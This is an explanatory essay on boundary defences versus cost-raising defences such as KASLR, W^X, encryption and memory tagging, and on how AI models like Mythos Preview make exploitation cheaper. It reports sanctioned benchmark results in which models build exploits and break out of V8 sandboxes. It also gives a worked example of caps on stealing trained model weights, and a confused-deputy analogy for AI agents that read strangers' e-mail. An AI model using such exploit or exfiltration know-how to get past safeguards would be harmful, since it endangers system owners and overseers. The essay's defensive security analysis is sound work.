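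The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel reduced to the few functions that keep programs apart and let them communicate. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code, written in the programming language C, always follows its specification. They had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into the processor's instructions, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, which removes that assumption. Further proofs show that the kernel stops a program from changing data without authorisation, interfering with other programs' resources or learning their secrets. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, finished the proof about secrets for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

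seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what users must still take on trust:

- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up, lie outside the proof. The developers review them by hand.
- The hardware must behave as the mathematical model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- Some devices, such as many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. They must be absent or well behaved, since one of them could overwrite the kernel.
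- The proof about secrets covers only the channels in the model. It leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes.

Anyone who builds a product on seL4 also has to configure it correctly. If they give two components permission to write to each other's memory, the proof does not guarantee that those components are isolated from each other. The assumptions can also be inconvenient to meet. The proof about information flow used to require a single timetable, fixed when the kernel was built, that set the slice of time each group of programs got. Proofcraft found that this made the protection hard to use in practice, and in June 2026 announced a verified version that can switch between timetables.

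In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers must work together consistently. The abstract, which Jones (2017) posted to a safety engineers' mailing list, reports 16 bugs, all caused by violated assumptions and many with serious consequences, such as crashed servers or wrong results. Faria (2017) thought the abstract alone might mislead and replied with a passage from the study that places the bugs in the specifications, in the code joining the verified part to the rest of the system, and in auxiliary tools. The team spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

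Until recently, few projects had the resources for proofs of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read image files. OpenNET (2026), a Russian-language technology site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

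According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim covers 239 test programs, each of which passes data to a library in a particular way. This is narrower than a claim that 123 libraries are secure. For any input under 64 megabytes, each test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This result is for a model of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, running a program that does one thing at a time.

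Anyone who relies on the proofs assumes that their use of the library stays within these limits. The proofs do not cover a 65-megabyte file, and attackers can choose the size of the files they send, so an application has to reject files over the limit before they reach the library. The proofs also do not cover an application that calls other functions in the library or runs several tasks at once. They do not apply to a copy compiled for the Intel processor in an office computer, because they concern the compiled instructions, which differ between processors. A library can also satisfy the claim and still give wrong answers, since the claim only excludes crashes and similar failures.

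In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Anthropic project supports their argument. According to OpenNET, the project also produced an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To check whether that description matched the real Python, the team had to run more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed on roughly 850 programs, all of them known edge cases.

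Proof can nevertheless greatly reduce what people have to check. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A sceptic can leave the proof to the checking program and read only the 26,000 lines. That is still a lot of reading, but Anderson's requirement that people be able to examine the mechanism completely then applies to a text about 250 times shorter than the proof.

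### Three ways of failing

A breach means that something in S was false, either about the code or about the layers it runs on. The owner can also suffer harm while the boundary holds, if E did not include that harm.

Coding errors are the most familiar cause of boundary failure. Many flaws in virtual machine monitors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes outside the area of memory it should be using. Memory-safe languages such as Rust are designed to prevent these errors. But a monitor has to access hardware directly by raw memory address. Rust allows this in code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for avoiding memory errors.

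Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a flaw in one of these operations, in a monitor in production use. The flaw let a malicious guest write to the host's memory outside the permitted area. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host, and might have used it as one step in a larger attack, but the model did not manage to build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues withheld the product's name because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw.

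The unsafe operations, like the parts of Honeywell's operating system that ran with the memory check suspended, belong to the trusted base, and the language's guarantee depends on them. A memory-safe language is still worth using because it confines most of the search for memory errors to a small part of the code, though attackers also know to look there.

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, needed no coding error. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work still affects which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. An attacker can detect the difference by timing memory accesses. For example, when a program checks that a requested location is within the permitted range, the processor may predict that the check will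 succeed and read a forbidden location before the check has finished. The program never outputs the value, but an attacker can infer it from the timing.

In such a case the check is correct, and it runs every time. Designers had assumed that work the processor discards leaves no trace anyone else can detect, but this was false for most fast processors then on sale. Anderson's remark about hardware concerned faults, but these processors were working as their makers intended. The weakness was also harder to fix than a line of code because it was in chips people already owned. Makers of operating systems and browsers had to work around it, which made computers somewhat slower.

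A timing attack does not contradict seL4's confidentiality proof, because the proof's model leaves out timing. The proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, and the developers openly say that this assumption is false. A customer who saw only the word "confidentiality" could easily have expected the proof to cover timing attacks too.

The third kind of failure involves no false assumption. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could tell the system's compiler which file to write debugging information to. Lecture slides entitled *Confused Deputy* give the rest of the story. The compiler also recorded each customer's usage in a billing file, which it had permission to change but customers did not. A customer named the billing file as the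 place for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

The system could have met every requirement for a reference monitor here. The check ran, nobody had tampered with it, and it correctly identified the compiler's permissions. The boundary also prevented customers from writing to the billing file themselves. But the compiler was acting for both the customer and the system's administrator, and it used the administrator's permission to carry out the customer's request. An AI agent that reads a stranger's e-mail while holding its owner's permissions is in a similar position.

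Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities. A capability identifies a particular file and includes permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. This removes the confusion because each request includes the permission it needs. A stricter check on the compiler would only have stopped it from keeping the accounts.

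### Whether "impossible" means anything

Boundaries fail so often that it is reasonable to doubt whether "impossible" means anything for them. Microsoft has a regular day each month for repairs. In September 2026, *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a flaw in Linux's built-in virtual machine software that let a guest read and change the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, all of which rely on boundaries.

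Failures have turned up less readily in verified code than elsewhere, which suggests that "boundary" is not an empty word. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code, some 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers have an interest in this record, but outsiders have had similar results. All 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the verified protocols. The seL4 project also cites a study that used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study that produced no incorrect code in the tests.

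The doubt is much better founded for a boundary with a large, unproved trusted base. For the Windows kernel, S includes the assumption that millions of lines of code contain no flaw that an attacker could use to cross the boundary. The steady flow of repairs suggests that this assumption is almost always false. If so, P(S is false) is close to 1, and the formula P(E) ≤ P(S is false) puts no useful limit on P(E). The user is then protected only by the cost to an attacker of finding the next flaw before Microsoft does, so a claim about such a boundary should be stated as a claim about cost.

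Even so, repairing such a boundary achieves more than repairing a filter. When the bank adds a phrase to its filter's list, the attacker can reword the same attack. When a developer properly corrects a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, no attacker can use that flaw against the updated version, so they have to find a different one. Operators can sometimes remove the exposure without waiting for the correction. The Linux flaw allowed an escape only on hosts with nested virtualisation enabled, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own, so operators could prevent the escape by switching that option off.

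## Defences that are hard to classify

If a claim about the Windows kernel is really a claim about cost, the two kinds of defence may differ only in degree. The filter and the parameterised query are easy to tell apart, but many widely used defences resemble both. Four tests help to sort them:

- **Budget.** Does a larger budget buy success? It should against a cost-raising defence, but not against a boundary.
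- **Repair.** Does the maker treat a bypass as a defect to repair, or as something to expect?
- **Disclosure.** Does the defence survive an attacker who knows everything about it except the keys?
- **Failure.** When the defence fails, has a price changed, or has an assumption proved false?

The disclosure test goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a description of it. An owner can replace a key in minutes, but replacing a design may take years. The bank's filter does badly on this test because an attacker who has its list of forbidden phrases knows what to avoid. The parameterised query does better because it doesn't rely on a secret.

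No single test settles how to classify a defence. A maker may promise to repair a defence that fails every month, and the failure test gives a definite result only after something has gone wrong. The tests are most informative when their results conflict.

### Random addresses and non-executable memory

Many attacks start from a flaw that lets an outsider write to computer memory they should not be able to change. Two common defences make such a flaw harder to exploit.

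The first is kernel address space layout randomisation, or KASLR. Each time the computer starts, the operating system loads its kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite kernel memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. Suppose there are 512 possible positions and a wrong guess crashes the machine. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/512, and the attacker can't rule out positions one by one, because the kernel moves again after every restart. The formula c/p gives an average of 512 attempts, nearly all ending in a crash that somebody may notice. If the operator takes the machine offline after the third crash, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.6%.

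A separate information leak removes this protection. The main parts of the kernel stay at fixed distances from one another, so one leaked address can reveal the rest. If a routine always lies 3,000 bytes after the kernel's starting point, and the attacker learns that it is now at address 903,000, then the kernel starts at 900,000. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1 in 512 to certainty, even though the randomisation worked as designed. Carlini and colleagues describe using one flaw to read kernel memory and a second to write to it. They also report a bypass that involved no illegal read, because the kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs one of its own addresses.

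The second defence is W^X ("write xor execute"). The system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. Without this rule, an attacker can hide instructions in data sent to a program, such as an image, and then get the processor to run them. With it, the processor checks the marking whenever it fetches an instruction, and does not run anything from a region that holds data. Microsoft's version is Data Execution Prevention (DEP). Like Saltzer and Schroeder's memory circuit, the check does not rely on a secret that an attacker could guess.

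However, an attacker may not need to introduce new instructions. In return-oriented programming, they string together fragments of the program's existing code in a new order. Every fragment comes from executable memory, so W^X does not block it. The attacker still needs to know where the fragments are, and address randomisation hides their locations, so the two defences work better together. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview took complete control of a FreeBSD file server by reusing existing kernel code. The FreeBSD operating system did not randomise its kernel's address, so the model needed no separate leak to find that code.

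The same report calls KASLR and W^X "hard barriers", but Microsoft counts KASLR and DEP among the defence-in-depth features it does not fix by default. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions.

Carlini and colleagues asked which mitigations would hold up against a model that works through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. Some mitigations only add such steps, but W^X prevents the processor from running data as code no matter how long an attacker tries. Similarly, an attacker who has a single write flaw and cannot tolerate crashes needs another flaw to get past KASLR, because more work on the first will not be enough.

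Microsoft was deciding which failures to promise to repair, but a customer wants to know whether an attacker can take over the computer. Neither W^X nor KASLR can rule that out. W^X still allows code reuse, and KASLR depends on a secret that any part of the kernel could leak. An attacker can usually find or buy such a leak.

KASLR is a cost-raising defence, though much of the difficulty it adds comes from making the attacker find a second flaw rather than repeat the attack. W^X is a boundary for the narrow claim that the processor will not run data as code, but only a cost-raising defence for the broader claim that an attacker cannot control what the program does. Carlini and colleagues are right to recommend both, but a reader who took "hard barrier" to mean a boundary around the kernel would expect too much of these features.

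### Encryption

A cipher turns a message into apparent noise that only someone with the key can turn back. The most widely used one is the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. Its 128-bit version has a key of 128 binary digits, so there are

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible keys. Anyone may try them all, just as they could with Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password, so by its form this is a cost-raising defence. But a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. If a dollar bought 10¹⁸ guesses, trying every key would cost $340 quintillion, roughly three million years of the world's economic output. An attacker with $1 billion would have about one chance in 340 billion. If computing became a million times cheaper, the full search would still cost about three years of world output.

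A larger budget therefore improves an attacker's chance of success, but no budget that anyone has makes that chance worth having. Engineers can treat the cipher as a boundary by adding two assumptions to S, that nobody can carry out anything like 2¹²⁸ operations and that nobody has a method much faster than guessing. The first is about as safe as an assumption can be, but the second is unproved.

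The position is slightly better for public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that many such schemes have a proof that an efficient attack would also provide an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem. He adds that it remains an open question how hard the problem is.

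People trust AES mainly because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Anderson distrusted this kind of evidence, but two decades of public attacks by specialists who know the whole design are much stronger evidence than two weeks of testing. Researchers also attack weakened versions to see how close they are to breaking the full cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and it does not work against all ten rounds.

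The same work included a more damaging attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the holder of a key. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's competition for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a non-specialist researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

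For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion operations a second, the attack now takes under five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. The number of operations still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so doubling the size would restore the intended strength but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

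HAWK-256 fits both categories under the failure test. The work needed to attack it fell by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million, because an assumption was false. The mathematical structure behind HAWK contained a symmetry that an attacker could use. In cryptography, a false assumption generally reduces the work an attack needs, and the size of the reduction determines how much of the boundary remains. Anthropic mentions an earlier NIST candidate, SIKE, that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

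An algorithm can also be a boundary at one key length and a cost-raising defence at another. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found cheaper ways to attack RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, at the old key length of 1,024 bits, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

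HAWK was never in use, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, that the public faces no immediate threat, and that NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that a discovery disclosed through the US government was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use.

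Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are affected from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points out that its list of algorithms to look for includes 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of public-key cryptography, but not RSA. He concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst is less sure and raises a strong objection, which is that the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Valsorda also notes that the agency now accepts a stopgap it previously advised against, but this is better evidence of haste than of which algorithm is weak.

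The companies and agencies have not published the cost of an attack either. The affected algorithms might now resemble short RSA keys, which a rich attacker can break at a price, or they might be closer to SIKE. Valsorda thinks the official statement that there is no "immediate and widespread" threat could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations can afford. In either case, anyone who claimed last year that these algorithms had no such weakness was already wrong, because the code has not changed since.

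Reducing the computation an attack needs does not always weaken a boundary. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published a method by which a future quantum computer could attack two of the post-quantum standards. The method lowers the theoretical number of operations required, but it doesn't help any real attacker, because the attack would still take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

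Encryption looks like a boundary on the repair test, because Microsoft promises to fix Windows' cryptographic software if it departs from the published specification or leaks sensitive data. But a software fix doesn't help if the specification itself describes a weak algorithm, and users then have to switch to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

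Switching algorithms also cannot protect messages already sent. Hurst notes that anyone who recorded today's traffic will still have their copy after both ends upgrade. With signatures, if an attacker can forge certificates under an old algorithm, a computer stays exposed for as long as it accepts that algorithm, even if it also accepts the replacement.

### Limits on attempts and outgoing data

Some defences enforce a number. The PIN in the Common Criteria example lasted about 42 hours because the lockout only slowed the attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Suppose the system instead disables the account after ten wrong guesses, until the customer visits a branch with a passport. With N equally likely PINs and at most k guesses, the chance of success is no more than

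k / N = 10 / 5,026,

or about 0.2%. A faster computer doesn't help the attacker, and neither does another month. The PIN on its own is a cost-raising defence, and the counter is a boundary around the number of attempts. Together they turn a cost into a bound on the attacker's chance. The operator who takes a machine offline after three crashes does the same for KASLR.

The bound holds only if the PINs are unpredictable and nobody can reset the counter, whether by cutting the power or by persuading branch staff to do it. If one customer in ten picks a PIN from the ten most popular, an attacker who tries those ten succeeds 10% of the time, which is fifty times the rate given by the formula.

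The limit also applies per account, not per attacker. Someone with a list of 100,000 account numbers can make ten guesses at each and expect to get into about 199 of them. A larger budget therefore doesn't help an attacker get into one particular customer's account, but it helps a great deal against the bank as a whole. A limit on failed guesses across the whole bank would close this gap, but it would also let a vandal lock everyone out by deliberately guessing wrong.

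The same reasoning applies to caps on outgoing data. Suppose a company keeps a one-terabyte file, such as the numbers that make up a trained AI model, on a computer whose only outside connection can carry at most one gigabyte a day. A thief who controls the computer needs at least 1,000 days to send the whole file. If the company inspects the computer every 30 days and any inspection would reveal the theft, the thief gets at most 30 gigabytes, or 3% of the file. This assumes that the thief cannot change the cap, carry out a disk or shrink the file. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would take only 250 days to send.

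Such a cap protects only large items. A 32-byte encryption key on the same computer would use about a thirty-millionth of the daily allowance. The company can truthfully claim that no more than a gigabyte leaves each day, but it still has to show that losing any gigabyte of its data would do little harm.

The four tests give these answers for the cases so far:

| Defence | Does a larger budget help? | Does the maker repair bypasses? | Does it survive disclosure of everything but the keys? | What does a failure mean? |
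|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web filter | Yes | Yes, but expects more | Poorly | The attacker paid for enough attempts |
| KASLR | Yes, it can buy a leak | Not by default at Microsoft | Yes, while the address stays secret | The attacker found a second flaw |
| W^X | Only for attacks that reuse existing code | Not by default at Microsoft | Yes | Usually, the attacker reused existing code |
| 128-bit encryption | Not at any realistic level | Yes, by changing the code or the algorithm | Yes | An assumption was false |
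| Attempt limit | Only across many accounts | Normally | Yes | A lucky guess within the bound, or a false assumption |
| Parameterised query | No | Yes | Yes | An assumption was false |

Whether a defence sets a boundary or raises the cost of an attack depends on the claim as well as the mechanism. W^X and the attempt limit each set a boundary for one claim and raise the cost of an attack for another. There is little point in classifying a product until someone has stated what it is supposed to prevent, and for whom.

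### Is every boundary only a high price?

A sceptic could accept all this and still hold that a boundary is just a defence with a very high price. The argument has four steps:

1. Every boundary depends on assumptions.
2. With enough money, an attacker can find a false assumption or make a true one false.
3. Every boundary therefore has a price at which an attacker gets through.
4. A defence with such a price is a cost-raising defence.

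Step 1 holds even for the one-time pad, which is the best objection to it. The pad is a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and is never used again. Every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot learn from the text which one is right. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. The pad needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power, but its security still depends on users generating the key at random, keeping it secret and using it only once.

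Step 2 is much weaker. An attacker with money can pay someone to find an existing flaw or bribe a programmer to add one, but no amount of spending will uncover a flaw in code that has none or make a correct proof incorrect. Bribery also falls outside the bank's claim about its parameterised query, which assumed that the programmers followed the pattern. A corrupt programmer shows that the bank needs other defences as well, not that enough money would let an attacker break the query through typed text. The sceptic's argument is stronger for something like the Windows kernel, where there is almost always another flaw to find.

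Step 3 wrongly converts a probability into a cost. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a boundary has no flaw, and that $10,000 of searching will find a flaw if there is one. An attacker who spends $10,000 then has a 5% chance of a breach. Spending $200,000 or even $10 million on the same system doesn't raise that chance, because more searching can't find a flaw that isn't there. Dividing $10,000 by 5% gives an expected cost of $200,000 per breach, but that figure is meaningful only for an attacker who can search 20 independent systems of this quality and doesn't mind which one fails.

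The objection to step 4 applies even when breaching a boundary has a price. Suppose a filter costs $5,000 to defeat by repeated attempts, and the cheapest way to breach a boundary is to bribe an administrator with $5,000. An attacker today might not care which one they face. If automation then makes each attempt a hundred times cheaper, defeating the filter costs $50, but the bribe still costs $5,000.

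## What happens when AI makes attacks cheaper

Language models already do some of an attacker's work for a small fraction of what it used to cost. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues predicted that mitigations whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against attackers who use models. Friction here means work that is tedious but possible. To turn a flaw into an exploit, an attacker may have to try hundreds of memory layouts, work out why each attempt crashed, and adapt the result to one version of the target. Few people can do this, and their time is expensive. An attacker with a capable model can run many attempts in parallel and pay only for the computing.

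Carlini and colleagues gave some evidence for the prediction. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment, although the test left out the sandbox that normally confines a compromised web page. Mythos Preview also used a report of a known Linux flaw to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This took half a day and cost under $1,000, whereas a skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the research organisation Epoch AI also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws.

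A defence that forces an attacker to find an extra flaw is worth only as much as that flaw costs to find. Carlini and colleagues expected KASLR, which hides the kernel's location in memory, to keep its value because it forces the attacker to find a second flaw, but models make that flaw cheaper to find too. Suppose an attack costs $120,000, with two flaws at $50,000 each and $20,000 of tedious work. If a model makes only the tedious work 99% cheaper, the total falls by about a sixth, to $100,200. If it also makes flaws 90% cheaper to find, the total falls to $10,200. Mythos Preview has combined two, three or four flaws to take over Linux in nearly a dozen cases.

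### Exploits with the mitigations switched on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well standard mitigations stand up to AI agents. It used 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary user programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had two hours to build an exploit that ran code with unauthorised privileges. To prove success, it had to retrieve a secret that was inaccessible without those privileges. A second agent checked that the exploit had used the intended flaw.

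In the first round, the mitigations and the safeguards that developers normally put around their models were off. Wang and colleagues then re-ran the successful tasks with standard mitigations on. For user programs, these included address randomisation and stack canaries, secret values that show when an attack has overwritten the memory next to them. V8 had address randomisation and a sandbox that confines damage to the engine's own data. The kernel had kernel address randomisation (KASLR) and a restriction on user namespaces, which let ordinary programs reach more of the kernel.

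| Model | User programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models, added together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The same mitigations stopped every exploit by the four weaker models but only 71% of those by Mythos Preview. How well a mitigation works therefore depends on which model the attacker uses, and a software maker who had tested its defences only against Claude Opus 4.6 would have concluded that they were complete. The ranking of models can also change with the target. The mitigations stopped a much smaller share of Mythos Preview's V8 exploits than of GPT-5.5's, but a larger share of its kernel exploits, though the kernel numbers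 are small. A defender has to plan for an attacker who can use both models.

These results also qualify the friction prediction. Carlini and colleagues expected address randomisation, among other defences, to last, and it was on in all three groups of tasks. The mitigations blocked most of the best model's exploits, but a quarter or more still worked in the kernel and V8. Some successful agents guessed the few address bits they needed, and others found a location that the randomisation did not cover.

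Part of the drop may be due to chance. Each model had one attempt at each task, and Wang and colleagues re-ran only the tasks that a model had solved. A model that solves a certain kind of task half the time will lose about half of those successes in a second round, even if nothing changes. In this respect, the table makes the mitigations look more effective than they are.

The time limit has the same effect. With the mitigations off and six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about half an hour. A real attacker may have weeks. A real attacker can also use any flaw that works, but the table counts a success only when the model used the intended one. It leaves out 69 further tasks in which Mythos Preview retrieved the secret through a different flaw.

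Other features of the design make attacks look easier than they would be in practice. The agents started with a known flaw and an input that triggered it, so the figures leave out the cost of finding one. The V8 targets were standalone copies of the engine, without the rest of the browser's defences. Wang and colleagues also did not test Windows, iOS or Android.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a second test, ExploitBench, which gave the models more attempts. It covers 41 V8 flaws, with the engine's sandbox switched on. Over several trials per flaw, Mythos Preview broke out of the sandbox and took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41. No other model did this for any flaw with the standard tools. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every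 time. A capable model can therefore also make attackers less dependent on luck, which matters when they may get only one chance.

### Later models

Models have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym tasks, compared with 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%, in May, though different laboratories ran these tests and the conditions may not match. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because models may have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws that appeared between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The perfect score on the original test therefore exaggerates what the model can do with a new flaw, but the gap between the two models is real.

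The newest result for hardened software is more encouraging for defenders. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents compiled versions of a program from before and after a repair, but no source code or description of the flaw. An agent using GPT-5.6 found the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20. When those 20 were rerun with standard hardening switched on, the agent succeeded in two. The sample is small, and chance may again explain part of the drop, but the hardening still stopped most of the exploits by a model released after Mythos Preview.

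Agents also still fail at much of the hardest work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

How long a mitigation stays useful also depends on how quickly cheap attacks spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities in June similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks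 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 ExploitGym tasks without the mitigations, but on none of them with the mitigations on. An attacker using an open-weight model of similar ability would probably have done no better in two hours, but that protection may not last long. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months.

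### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Attackers have already used an AI model against Apple's most ambitious recent mitigation, which is built mainly on memory tagging. Each small block of memory carries a tag, and so does each pointer, the stored address that a program uses to reach the block. In the Arm design that Apple built on, each tag is a number with 16 possible values, and each block is 16 bytes. Whenever the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the block's and stops the program if they differ.

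Suppose a program stores a customer's name in a block of memory with tag 5, and the next block has tag 11. If a flaw makes the program try to write an overlong name past the end of the first block, the processor stops the write because the program's pointer has tag 5. The system can also change a block's tag when the program has finished with it, so that an old pointer no longer matches.

An attacker who has to guess a tag has about one chance in 16 of being right, and a wrong guess usually causes a crash that somebody may notice. Tagging also can't detect misuse of memory through a pointer with the correct tag. Like W^X, it therefore sets a boundary only for the narrow claim that no access with the wrong tag goes through. For an attacker trying to take over the computer, it only raises the cost.

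Apple combined tagging with other protections and called the result Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) lists hardware-locked areas that keep the kernel's most sensitive data read-only, and a monitor above the kernel that blocks unauthorised changes to the map of memory. Calif, a small security company, writes that Apple spent five years on MIE and that, according to Apple's research, it disrupts every public exploit chain against modern versions of iOS. That is a strong result, but it concerns exploits that already existed, so it doesn't show how well MIE would withstand an adaptive attack.

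Bruce Dang of Calif found two flaws in the Mac's operating system on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May he and two colleagues had a working exploit. It gives an ordinary user account full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and MIE switched on. As far as Calif knows, it was the first public exploit of its kind on such hardware. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout the exploit's development. Calif says that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar classes, but that getting past a new mitigation without help can be hard for it, so the human experts helped with that part.

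Comparing Calif's five days with Apple's five years is misleading because the exploit depended on two particular flaws, which Apple repaired in macOS 26.6. The next attacker needs new flaws and still has to get past MIE, which *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) describes as a mesh of filters that blocks many classes of flaw. Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken on a Mac without MIE, or without the model, so the case puts an upper limit on the effort an attack takes but doesn't show how much of that effort was due to MIE.

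Calif concludes that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof", and that as AI finds more flaws, some will inevitably be powerful enough to get past it. Suppose MIE makes 49 out of every 50 flaws useless to an attacker, who must then find 50 on average to get one that works. If each flaw costs $20,000 to find, a usable one costs $1 million. If the cost per flaw falls to $500, a usable one costs $25,000. MIE still multiplies the attacker's search costs by 50, but it gives less protection because each flaw is cheaper to find.

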